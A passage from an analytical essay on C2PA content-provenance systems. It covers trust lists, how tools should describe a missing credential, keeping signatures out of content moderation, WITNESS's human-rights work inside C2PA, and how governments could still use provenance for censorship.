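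Competition between lists is another safeguard. The International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for the news industry, maintains a list of verified news publishers. A federation of community radio stations could do the same for its members. If a validator accepted several lists, no single organization could decide alone which publishers count as verified.

The drawback of letting tools use different trust lists is that one tool might call a signer trusted while another calls the same signer unknown. A careless or corrupt list operator could also admit forgers. Tools could reduce the confusion by naming the list that includes the signer, for example by showing "recognised by the radio federation" instead of "trusted".

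Appeals take time, and it is risky either to keep or to suspend a signer in the meantime. If the signer stays on the list, anyone who has stolen its key can keep signing fakes. If the list's operators suspend it at once, a false complaint can silence a station during the week of a protest. "Under review" would be a fairer interim label than "invalid", though some viewers would still take it as a sign of guilt.

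### Describing a missing mark

A neutral notice states what the tool looked for without suggesting why it found nothing. "No Content Credential found. Most genuine files don't have one" works well at present. The second sentence gives viewers the base rate they need, but it will need revising if most genuine files ever do have credentials. The notice would also be wrong for a news agency whose staff cameras sign everything, because a missing credential there is a real warning sign. "Expected credential missing" would be more useful in that case.

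Programs that score trustworthiness, like people who judge it, should treat a missing credential as missing information, not as a score of zero.

Wording has limits because viewers notice when some pictures in a feed carry a badge and others don't, even if the platform never mentions it. A platform could remove this difference from the feed by moving all capture credentials to a details page, but fewer people would then see credentials that could help them.

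### Showing only high-confidence results

Young and colleagues recommend that companies consider showing the public only high-confidence results, and clearly distinguish any weaker ones they do show. Forensic investigators would get access to the weaker signals. An attacker can forge a watermark, and a fingerprint search can return the wrong picture, so a tool that displayed every result could make a false match look like a real finding.

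The advice could also hide evidence that would help a witness. Suppose the newsroom stored a fingerprint of the unsigned phone video on the night of the shooting, with a reliable timestamp. A month later, the government claims somebody generated the video last week. A fingerprint match would lead people to the earlier copy, and comparing the two side by side would refute the government's date. But a fingerprint match can never be a high-confidence result, so a public tool that followed the advice strictly would show nothing.

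Investigators could still find and publish the match, but a village radio station or the witness's lawyer might not qualify as an investigator, while a police laboratory probably would. The government could then have better access to the evidence than the people it accuses of fakery.

A better rule would keep weak results out of labels and feeds but let anyone open them on a separate page. That page would list a fingerprint match as "possible" and show both pictures so people could compare them. Watermark detectors would need tighter limits to stop attackers from probing them.

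Microsoft's researchers recommend showing validated records from offline devices, while exploring displays that discourage people from relying too much on a signer with a low security level. If every record from a less secure camera were hidden, a witness with a cheap signing camera might gain nothing from using it.

California's coming rules may also limit how selective large platforms can be about the provenance data they show. Young and colleagues warn that requiring platforms to show any provenance data in a widely adopted format could spread insecure data, such as ordinary photo metadata that anyone can edit. A platform that has to make such data available should at least separate it clearly from signed records.

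### Keeping provenance checks out of moderation

A platform can show viewers a post's credential and the validator's findings without using either to decide whether the post stays up. Moderators apply the same rules to signed and unsigned posts. They might remove a video because it incites violence, or because a fact-checker has shown that it comes from a different country than the post claims, but never because it lacks a signature.

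An auditor could check whether signatures influence moderation by adding valid credentials to copies of a sample of removed posts and submitting them for a fresh decision. If the signed copies stayed up more often, the signatures would be affecting the decisions. Uploaders should also get a reason for a removal and a way to appeal.

Strictly separating provenance from moderation discards a signal that is easy to obtain. Moderators facing thousands of videos during a riot might reasonably want to examine the unsigned ones first, and they would catch some fakes sooner. A platform could allow this but forbid hiding unsigned videos while they await review.

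A manifest cannot enforce the separation. C2PA designed its data so that any compatible system could read and act on it automatically, whether that system is a newsroom's archive or a program that deletes unsigned posts.

### What governance changed inside C2PA

*Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory, 2025) describes how WITNESS tried to build protections into C2PA. WITNESS joined at the start, in 2021, and helped write the coalition's guiding principles, which refer to privacy, the needs of users around the world and the duty to review the specification for possible abuse. When a proposed feature threatened one of those commitments, WITNESS could cite a principle the companies had already accepted instead of arguing from scratch.

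WITNESS also pressed for a task force on threats and harms, which it co-chairs. It led an assessment that eventually listed 38 possible harms, and held consultations in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok. For each harm, the assessment recommends actions for the specification, the guidance or the response to misuse. Some of this work made it into C2PA's advice to developers, which explains how an interface can give people control over personal information in a manifest.

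These changes are real, but most affect how C2PA discusses and documents risks. Companies don't have to follow the guidance, and no formal mechanism holds them to its human rights recommendations. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory, who were describing their own organisation's work, thought it too early to tell whether C2PA would put the recommended protections ahead of commercial pressure. They also warned that a company could cite the guidance as proof that it had dealt with human rights without putting any of it into practice.

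WITNESS proposed a body to deal with products that meet the technical rules but break the law, violate human rights or go against the standard's purpose. The body would be independent of C2PA, the certificate authorities and the companies using the standard, and its members would come from different parts of the world. It would publish its procedures and accept appeals. It could recommend penalties, possibly including the loss of a product's certificates. In June 2025 the proposal was still at the conceptual stage.

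C2PA could give such a body real influence, because most makers want their products to be on the official trust list. The conformance programme already enforces security levels, so it could also attach privacy conditions to certification, such as refusing any camera app that adds the owner's name by default. But withdrawing a product's certificates could also silence its honest users, so the power to do so would have to come with the right of appeal.

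### Whether these limits can prevent censorship

None of these limits can stop a determined government. Even if a validator reports only whether a file has a valid signature from a listed signer, a government can order platforms to publish files that have one and block files that don't. It can do this without a true-or-false verdict from C2PA, because it can supply its own. Changing what validators report can't prevent this, because censors can use any result that is useful to readers.

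| Limit | How a government or platform can get around it |
|---|---|
| No verdict on truth | Announce that unsigned footage is false |
| Voluntary use | Make signing a condition of broadcasting or ranking |
| No required identity | Require a named credential or a registered device |
| Redaction | Reject files without a location |
| Contestable trust lists | Run its own list and validator |
| Neutral wording | Change the label in apps it controls |
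| Separation from moderation | Order the removal of unsigned posts |

C2PA's design limits make censorship harder to disguise. If the standard required names, a government could collect them while claiming only to follow an international standard. Because names are optional, the government has to pass a law or pressure companies, which journalists, courts and foreign governments may be able to challenge. This helps much less where the government can ignore the courts.

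Provenance systems protect photographers more firmly when they limit what the file and its issuer record, because this protection doesn't depend on anyone's later restraint. A government elected on a promise of press freedom may lose power, and its successor may seize a company's records of who signed what and demand names on future pictures. But the new government can't use an old picture's signature to recover a name that nobody recorded. It may still identify the photographer through phone records, witnesses or the view in the picture.
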